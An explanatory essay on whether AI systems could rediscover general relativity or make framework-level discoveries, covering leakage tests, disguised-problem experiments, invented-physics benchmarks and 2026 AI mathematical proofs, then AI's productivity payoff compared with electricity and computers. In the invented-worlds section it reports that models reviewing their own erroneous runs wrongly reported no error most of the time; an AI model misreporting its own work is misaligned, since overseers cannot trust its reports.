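Old collections contain misdated documents and modern footnotes, so models trained on them pick up later knowledge. An early version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Developers can also introduce modern ideas when they turn a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, keeping a training answer only if each of its words came from the historical source text or from a short list of function words such as "the".

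Both teams checked for leaks by measuring how improbable a model rates the description of a historical event. If the model gives the description a probability $p$, and the description is $b$ bytes long, its "surprisingness" is

$$-\frac{\log_2 p}{b}.$$

If the cutoff has worked, this number should rise for events after that date. Luo and colleagues tested 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found such a rise for the vintage models, while a modern model's results stayed comparatively flat. But an average over many events can't rule out a particular leak, and one stray footnote in the training data about starlight bending near the Sun could spoil a test of general relativity.

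### What a small model's failure shows

Nobody should expect a model that struggles with school science to rediscover relativity, so its failure is very weak evidence about larger models. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that language models could or could not do it at some size. If a model as small as GPT-1900 would fail 99% of the time even in the world where a larger one could succeed, then seeing it fail changes the odds against language models from 1 to 1 to only

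$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{1}{0.99} \approx 1.01 \text{ to } 1.$$

A success would be much more informative, provided the testers could rule out a leak.

Larger vintage models will help, but there may not be enough old text to train one that matches today's best systems. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text is available from before 1911.

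Einstein needed far less text than TypewriterLM was trained on, which would take a person about 300 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. If a trillion-token model failed the test, it might be because current methods need too much text to learn physics properly, which is a different weakness from being unable to have a new idea.

### Relativity in disguise

Testers could avoid the shortage of old text by giving a modern model a historical problem in disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on an OpenAI open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. In each case, the model had to pick which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. They ran each case 12 times with the usual names, 12 times with meaningless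 labels instead, and 12 times with those labels but without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

| Case | Usual names | Labels | Labels, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

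Guessing would score 50%. With the names gone, the model did no better than that overall, but it still got relativity right every time. The explanation in *Null Controls* is that relativity contains the expression

$$(1 - v^2)^{-1/2},$$

which is recognisable from its algebra whatever the letters are called. It is the factor $\gamma$ from the Lorentz transformations, with the speed of light set to 1. Changing the names therefore can't hide relativity from a model that has read about it.

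*Null Controls* concludes that, on these cases, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer instead of judging the explanations. The invented cases don't fit this conclusion well, because the model's score on them fell from 83% to 25% even though it can't have remembered them. Names help people understand a problem as well as recognise it, and the same may be true of models. The experiment is a good reason not to use disguised relativity as a test, but it used only one, fairly small model, so it doesn't show how much the best models rely on memory.

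### Tom Zahavy's argument

Perhaps no language model could pass, however large. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack a kind of reasoning that general relativity required. He distinguishes three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule. If rain wets the street and it rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds a rule from many examples, such as a street that was wet after every shower. Abduction guesses at an explanation. If the street is wet, perhaps it rained.

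Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that neither would have led to general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory fit so well that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Deduction can't supply the axioms, because it starts from them.

Einstein began working towards general relativity by imagining what someone would feel while falling from a roof, or while standing in an accelerating box far out in space. A language model has only words about falling, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of this leap. He thinks AI would need a simulated world in which it could act and observe what happens.

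He also concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity and could find the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein. He thinks a model could also notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. So by his own account, a model might pass Hassabis's 1911 test without making the leap, because Einstein had already published the main assumption by then.

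After 1905, physicists could see that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, contradicted special relativity, so the claim that they had no error to work from is too strong. Poincaré, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström all tried to resolve the contradiction. The error was a conflict between two theories rather than a bad prediction, but Zahavy accepts that AI could search for contradictions.

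It is also doubtful that the leap required physical sensation. Physicists had long known that a falling body obeys

$$m_i\, a = m_g\, g,$$

where $m_i$ is its resistance to acceleration and $m_g$ is the mass that gravity acts on. Experiments showed that the two masses are equal, so $a = g$ for every body. In a box accelerating upwards at $g$, everything that someone lets go of also seems to fall at $g$. A system could notice that match from text alone. But a library of physics contains countless coincidences, and Einstein decided that this one was the key to a new theory of gravity. Zahavy is on firmer ground here, because nobody has shown a language model making a choice like that without help.

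Later physicists often added new concepts without starting from any sensation or measurement. *Null Controls* examines eight such episodes in the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, and finds that in four of them mathematics came first. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark to cancel certain unwanted reactions in the theory, and experimenters later found it. An AI that is good at proofs might do well at such discoveries.

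### Physics in invented worlds

Testers can also invent a world whose laws no model has read. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses three invented worlds to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first world follows the law $F = mv$, so a force gives an object a speed instead of an acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

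The models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. They had to work out the rules, state them precisely and use them to make predictions, with a fresh session for each stage. They passed in 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and in none of 15 in the third.

In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. That mistake would be easy to make in the simpler $F = mv$ world, where a steady push moves a cart at a steady speed, so pushing for twice as long moves it twice as far. In ordinary physics without friction, a cart that starts from rest would go four times as far. When a run contained an error, the model's own review wrongly reported none at least two thirds of the time.

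The passes in the $F = mv$ world are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat physics they have read, and newer models may do better. The passes are weaker evidence against Zahavy's argument, because Zhang had already chosen which observations the models should explain, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that falling bodies were worth explaining again.

### Solutions, laws and frameworks

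Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three categories, which helps to separate what AI has done from what it hasn't.

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations | Predicting how proteins fold |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
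| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

They think new ideas are easy to come up with and that AI doesn't lack the creativity to do so. The hard part, in their view, is judging which ideas will be worth years of work. Good physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus in a field, but a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first.

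The categories overlap, as Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge. Schwarzschild only solved equations that Einstein had already found, but his solution turned out to describe black holes and changed how physicists understood the theory. Special relativity is also hard to classify, because Lorentz's equations would count as category B and Einstein's principles as category C. If an AI had produced the Lorentz transformations in 1904, its admirers and critics could have argued for years about their category.

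### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold is AI's best-known scientific success. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. About four million researchers have used it, according to Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯：人类已行至“奇点的山脚下”，AGI 或只剩几年* (2026).

Biologists had posed the problem decades earlier and had measured the many protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. In IISc's *Fireside Chat*, Hassabis describes choosing the problem because he wanted a very hard scientific one whose solution would also have many uses, especially in finding drugs.

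Shalyt and colleagues put AlphaFold in category A because it predicts protein shapes without giving a law of folding. They compare such systems to ancient astronomy, which could predict eclipses without a theory of gravity. A network trained on enough observations of the planets would have learned the oddity in Mercury's orbit and made excellent predictions, but nobody would have learned from those predictions that mass curves spacetime or that light bends near the Sun.

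This criticism of AlphaFold is fair only if a simple law of folding exists. Simple equations can describe the motion of planets partly because physicists can ignore nearly everything except the planets' mass, position and speed. Folding depends on thousands of atoms pulling on one another at once. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether AlphaFold has missed a law or none exists.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

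The strongest candidates for a great AI discovery are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to

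$$\left|\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

for some constant $C$ and all $x \ge 2$. Below $10^{16}$ there are about 279 trillion primes, and the best-known form of this bound puts the estimate within about 150 million of the true number.

Alpöge did more than pose the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed. The check guarantees that the theorem is true, but mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out whether it contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

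OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. It concerns large sets of equations such as

$$x_i - x_j = c_{ij} \pmod{k},$$

each of which links two unknowns. If a solution satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find, because choosing one unknown fixes every other unknown linked to it. The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few equations have to fail. For a large enough $k$, even telling sets in which 99% of the equations can hold from sets in which at most 1% can is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems.

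Computer scientists had already shown what would follow from the conjecture. One consequence concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

This proof more plausibly contains a new concept. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

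Two earlier results disproved conjectures. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, and Zhang reports that nine outside mathematicians helped to verify them. Shalyt and colleagues note that the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics.

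Anthropic's Fable then found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volumes. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. Fable's counterexample has a constant non-zero determinant but can't be undone. It was opaque at first, and much of the understanding came later, when mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation and generalised it.

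All four results answer questions that other people had asked, so they belong in category A, however difficult or important they are. A solution can also contain a framework. Évariste Galois developed the ideas that became group theory while working on the old question of which polynomial equations have solutions in terms of roots. The new construction in the Unique Games proof could prove similar if mathematicians find other uses for it. Shalyt and colleagues made their list in July 2026, before that proof and the Riemann proof, so the lack of AI entries in category C may need to be reconsidered in a few years.

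### Who asks the question

In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Hassabis said that AI systems still can't come up with an original hypothesis like Riemann's, according to Huxiu.

Computers have generated conjectures for decades. Shalyt and colleagues mention Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, which searches for formulas for constants such as $\pi$. Hassabis must therefore mean conjectures as important as Riemann's, and judging a conjecture's importance takes much longer than checking a proof. Riemann mentioned his in passing and set aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. It became famous because later mathematicians kept finding results that depended on it. Even an excellent conjecture that an AI made in 2026 could not have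 had time to prove as useful.

General relativity also began with a question that few people were asking. Max Planck, one of the first physicists to support special relativity, reportedly advised Einstein not to work on gravity, because he would not succeed and nobody would believe him if he did. A panel of experts rating research questions proposed by AI today could easily make the same mistake.

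## Is AI paying off more slowly than electricity and computers did?

AI has probably raised productivity only a little so far, but electricity and computers had done no better at the same age. General-purpose technologies take decades to spread, and firms usually have to rearrange their work before they gain much from them. If we compared AI in 2026 with electricity in 1950, most of the gap in productivity gains would come from the difference in age.

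### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* repeats some of David's figures for around 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb, when only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

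The delay had a lot to do with how steam-powered factories worked, which Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. One engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, by estimates from the time. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

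At first, factory owners replaced only the engine with electric motors. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the old belts and shafts. Other owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually owners put a separate motor on each machine and took the shafts down. In the 1890s most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as it would with one motor per group.

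Cheaper power mattered little, because Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up only about 5% of the cost of a product. The larger gain came from the layout, since managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarizing reports from manufacturers who were pleased with their motors, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

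Electric motors provided under 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. David described the shift to electric factories as a "long-delayed and far from automatic business" that gained momentum only after 1914–17 (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate).

Productivity growth picked up soon afterwards. Devine reports that output per hour in manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after. His index rises from 186.6 in 1919 to 321.5 in 1929, or 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years.

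Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that David also found a link between the installation of motors and faster growth in total factor productivity, which rose by five percentage points in the 1920s. This doesn't prove that motors caused the whole acceleration, since manufacturers were also adopting assembly lines. But assembly lines would have been much harder to set up under a ceiling full of shafts and belts.

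### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

David wrote about electricity because of a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David thought someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

A few years later, the effect of computers did appear in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the two decades to 1994, according to Chicago Booth, then nearly 3% a year until the mid-2000s. This faster growth lasted only about ten years, whereas manufacturing productivity kept growing quickly for decades after 1919. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) mention Gordon's explanation, that computers gave productivity a one-time boost.

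In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked Solow's question about AI: why had productivity growth halved while AI was matching people at more and more tasks? In 2021 they published a theory of the delay, the productivity J-curve. According to this theory, new technologies at first make productivity look worse than it is, and later make it look better than it is.

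Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and ten employees spend a year cleaning up the firm's records, retraining colleagues and redesigning how it handles orders. Recorded output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so labour productivity appears to fall by 10%. But the ten employees have produced a valuable new way of working, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. If it is worth the $1 million of lost output, true productivity hasn't changed.

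Some years later the same 100 people produce $12 million, so recorded productivity has risen by a third from its low point. That overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on an earlier, unrecorded investment of $1 million. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

The theory is plausible, and *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) points to a J-shape in the productivity of individual manufacturing firms. But the theory also makes disappointing figures easy to excuse. Firms can spend just as much effort reorganizing around a technology that never pays off, and their productivity will dip in the same way, so an early dip is weak evidence of later gains.

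Brynjolfsson thinks the dip is over. He believes productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the curve, according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

### Four technologies on one clock

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare electricity, computers, the internet and AI by counting years from what they call the first usable product. They start electricity at the 1896 transmission line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, computers at the first mass-market PCs in 1977, the internet at its commercial opening in 1995, and AI at the language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

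By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and faster than computers. Seven years after the first PCs, 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work, and after 16 years 46% did. The internet reached 42% after six years. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% used generative AI for their jobs. Electricity spread more slowly than all three. Eight years after Niagara, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power.

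Home adoption followed a similar order. Between 39 and 45% of adults used generative AI five or six years after GPT-2's release. Internet access reached that share of households in five years, while PCs took 22 years and electric service took 26.

These results depend on the starting dates, and two of the dates are odd. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, and OpenAI at first released only a small version of it. Counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, much faster than the internet did. Counted from 2012, the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that Esposito and Zhang treat as AI's breakthrough, AI took more than 13 years to reach that share, much longer than the internet did.

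Niagara is a strange starting point for electricity, because Edison had been selling power since 1882. Devine reports that factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, and that about 250 motors of an improved design were running in American cities by late 1886. Motors took 22 years to supply a tenth of factory power counting from 1882, compared with eight counting from Niagara.

AI's lead over computers depends less on the choice of start date, provided both are counted from the same stage. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's breakthrough, which for computers is the microprocessor of 1971. For two of the technologies they identify a "mass standard" as well, the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for AI. Computers reached 46% of workers 22 years after the breakthrough and 12 years after the mass standard. AI reached nearly the same share about 13.5 years after its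 breakthrough and about 3.5 years after ChatGPT.

Adoption differs from payoff, but the same dates let us compare how long each technology took to raise productivity. The table dates the start of faster productivity growth to 1919 for electricity and 1995 for computers.

| Clock starts at | Electricity: years to 1919 | Computers: years to 1995 | AI: age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 37–40 | 24 | 14 |
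| First usable product | 23 | 18 | Nearly 8 |
| Mass standard | No date given | 14 | 4 |

Whichever row one uses, AI is younger than electricity or computers were when productivity growth sped up. AI would look slower than computers only if one counted from a much earlier start, such as the beginning of AI research in the 1950s, some seventy years ago. The computer boom came about fifty years after the invention of the transistor in the 1940s. Even from that start, AI would be younger than electricity was in 1919, 88 years after Faraday's induction ring.

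AI isn't paying off more slowly than electricity and computers did, but this is a weak reason to expect a boom. Economists study electricity and computers because both eventually paid off. Nobody has compared AI's timeline with those of technologies that disappointed, and many of them may have looked just as promising after eight years.

### Any use and daily use

Far more people have tried AI than rely on it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. This makes AI's adoption look less impressive next to electricity's, because someone who asks a chatbot to reword one email a month counts as a user, whereas the electricity figures measure electric motors' share of all the power available to drive machines. The computer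 and internet figures have the same weakness, since they also count anyone who used the technology at work.

Surveys of firms differ even more. Baily and colleagues report that the Census Bureau found about 17% of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had found 88% the previous November. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, few of them large, whereas McKinsey's sample was not representative and included many people who worked for large corporations. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI.

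The wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use by several percentage points. In October 2025, 10% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In November the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to 17%. By October 2026 it was 24%.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and concluded that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had already made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Many firms may be at the stage the Taftville mill was at when it had a new motor but still used its old shafts.

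### What American productivity figures show so far

American productivity has been growing faster, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Syverson (2026) puts labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year. In 2024 it was 2.7%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

At the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely later. The Kansas City Fed found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained only a small share of the overall change. Most of the net pickup came from a fairly small group of industries.

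The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first thought that gains inside firms weren't yet visible in national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after statisticians revised the figures sharply upwards. But Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It shows productivity growth of only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. A few good years can't settle the question, because in earlier booms from general-purpose technologies, labour productivity grew by more than 2.5% a year for a decade or longer, according to EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity*.

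The building of data centres is easier to see in the economy, though it is a different thing from higher productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate its effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that American firms import 75% of what they buy for this purpose, and imports don't add to GDP, so the direct effect is about

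$$1.3\% \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3\%.$$

The full model, which allows for changes in interest rates and other reactions, gives the same figure. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so increases their spending, brings the total to about 0.6%.

This money counts towards GDP as firms spend it, even if the data centres turn out to be useless. Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gains from AI. He believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

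Employment figures rule out a very sudden effect from AI, but little else. Esposito and Zhang compared job gains and losses in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no clear difference between industries where language models could do more of the work and those where they could do less. In their economic model, a large AI improvement that arrived all at once would cut paid hours by 4.6% almost immediately, and nothing like that has happened. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would dip by only about a quarter of a percent, which they note would look the same in the payroll data as no effect.

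### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon $400 that American productivity growth, in private business outside farming, will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth at that rate would raise productivity by about 19% in total. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by Brynjolfsson's co-author Andrew McAfee, notes that Brynjolfsson has not yet claimed victory.

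The strong figures since 2024 have helped him, but the bet has three years left. If growth averaged 2% a year up to the third quarter of 2026, it could slow to an average of 1.4% after that and still average 1.8% over the whole bet. If it averaged only 1.5% up to then, it would have to average 2.4% for the rest of the bet to reach 1.8% overall.

The bet is a better test of Gordon's pessimism about growth than of AI. It had been running for nearly three years when ChatGPT came out, and Brynjolfsson wins if growth is high enough, whatever the cause. If Carollo and colleagues are right about the recent pickup, Brynjolfsson could win the $400 without AI having contributed much to growth.

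### Acemoglu's low estimate

Forecasts for the next decade differ by more than a factor of ten. Acemoglu made one of the lowest in a 2024 article in the journal Economic Policy, which the Richmond Fed cites for its view that very large gains are hard to reach. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI affects by the saving in costs there. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of work, measured by its value, and that firms would find it profitable to use in 23% of that work within ten years. Experiments suggested that it saves 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks in question. The total gain in productivity over ten years is therefore about

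$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.54 \approx 0.7\%,$$

or less than 0.1% a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are out of date. The 27% comes from experiments with models from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become far cheaper and more capable. If firms found AI profitable in 80% of the affected work and it saved half the labour cost, the same formula would give 4.3% over ten years, which is about six times the original estimate but still much less than the computer boom added.

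A more serious problem is that the method assumes firms keep doing the same tasks in the same way. An economist who applied it to electric motors in 1900 would have found that driving machinery made up about 5% of total costs, concluded that motors could never save more than that, and missed the gain from rearranging the factory. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out any speed-up in research and projects that firms would not have attempted without AI, such as the Bun rewrite. It is a reasonable estimate of what AI of that period could save in existing tasks, but a poor guide to the total effect.

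Some other forecasts are lower than the recalculated figure, and some are higher. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a few months later. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But even its revised estimate would mean a large gain for an economy whose productivity grew 1.5% a year in the 2010s.

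### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did, because people have to spend time checking its work, which he calls a "verification tax". A spreadsheet can pass on a mistake that someone typed in, but it does the arithmetic correctly. A language model can produce a legal brief with convincing references to cases that don't exist.

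A simple formula shows when the tax is too high. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, prompting the AI and checking its draft takes $c$ minutes, and the draft is good enough with probability $p$. If a person redoes the work whenever the draft fails, the average time with AI is

$$c + (1-p)\,T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $c < pT$. For an hour-long task and a draft that is right 90% of the time, 20 minutes of prompting and checking gives an average of 26 minutes, a large saving. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56, and the AI is hardly worth using. A more accurate model wouldn't help much either. With $p$ at 99%, the average would still be over 50 minutes, unless people felt able to stop checking every draft.

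Frey's two main examples fit this well. An AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive on average, with the largest gains for novices. The workers' tasks were standardized and their answers were easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on software they knew well took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. But they used tools from early 2025, which are very old for this field. Sumner's port of Bun went much better a year later, partly because he could check the new program against the old one.

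Checking can also become easier. A computer can verify a Lean proof of any length, and programmers can test code automatically. Law and medicine have no equivalent yet, and Frey thinks they need audit trails, professional standards and clear rules about who is responsible for errors. These are the kind of investments the J-curve describes, like redesigning factories for electricity. Frey gives a good reason for AI's gains to come slowly, but they will stay small only if checking remains difficult, and he doesn't show that it will.

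### Why some technologies raise growth for longer

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while they are spreading. Once everyone who wants a barcode scanner has one, productivity stays higher, but scanners no longer make it grow. Baily and colleagues argue that two types of technology raise growth for longer, and that generative AI is probably both.

A general-purpose technology keeps improving and prompts further inventions, and each improvement starts a new round of adoption. Electric motors, for example, first replaced steam engines, then powered separate groups of machines, and finally let managers redesign the layout of the whole factory floor.

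The other is an invention in the method of invention, a tool such as the microscope that makes research itself more productive. Suppose an ordinary invention raises productivity by 5% over ten years and then has no further effect. Now suppose a research tool raises yearly productivity growth from 1% to 1.1% for as long as people use it. After fifty years its effect is

$$\left(\frac{1.011}{1.010}\right)^{50} \approx 1.05,$$

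or the same 5%, and it is still growing. For most of that time the research tool would look less impressive, so a low figure for AI's first few years tells us little about its value to research.

Baily and colleagues have better evidence that researchers use AI than that AI speeds up their work overall. They cite a rise in AI-related patents, scientists' heavy use of Claude, and about sixty public companies a quarter that mentioned AI in connection with research in 2023. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence that AI can do research, but they will make few firms more productive.

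They also caution that firms may not reorganize and that investors may have built too many data centres. They add that earlier forms of AI, such as the machine learning behind search engines and product recommendations, already contributed to the growth rates of the past two decades. If that contribution is now fading, generative AI will have to replace it before it can raise growth.

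## Are important discoveries harder to make now?

In most fields that economists have measured, a gain of a given size takes much more research than it used to. Some people therefore think it unfair to compare today's results directly with those of the early twentieth century. If the first researchers made the easiest discoveries, an equally large advance today is a greater achievement.

The usual examples of discoveries getting harder come from physics. According to UnHerd (2018), Ernest Rutherford was the only author of the 1911 paper announcing the atomic nucleus, while the two papers announcing the Higgs particle in 2012 had about a thousand authors each. The physicist Paul Dirac recalled the years between the wars as a time when "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". On Do the Math, Murphy makes a similar point about medicine, noting that researchers had vaccines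 for smallpox and rabies before 1900, but cancer remains hard to treat despite far more funding.

Scientists try the easier problems first. They also have more to learn before they can add anything, which New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* calls the "burden of knowledge". Inventors now get their first patent later in life and work in larger teams than they used to. Gordon argued that some gains can happen only once. On this view, large discoveries are still possible but take more effort.

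### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that price with a simple equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{research productivity} \times S.$$

The left side is the yearly growth rate of whatever the research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip. $S$ is research effort, measured as spending on research divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing growth by effort gives research productivity.

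Their best-known case is Moore's law. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.35,$$

or 35% a year, and they treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up research spending by 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that effort had grown 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed the same, density would have ended up growing 18 times as fast. It grew at the same rate, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8% a year.

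Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, which led Nintil to suggest that some companies were getting worse at finding ideas, not that ideas were getting harder to find. But Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

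The table gives some of their other results. For crops, it counts only research on better seeds. For diseases, effort is the number of published clinical trials, and progress is years of life saved.

| What the research improved | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
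| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Survival from all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

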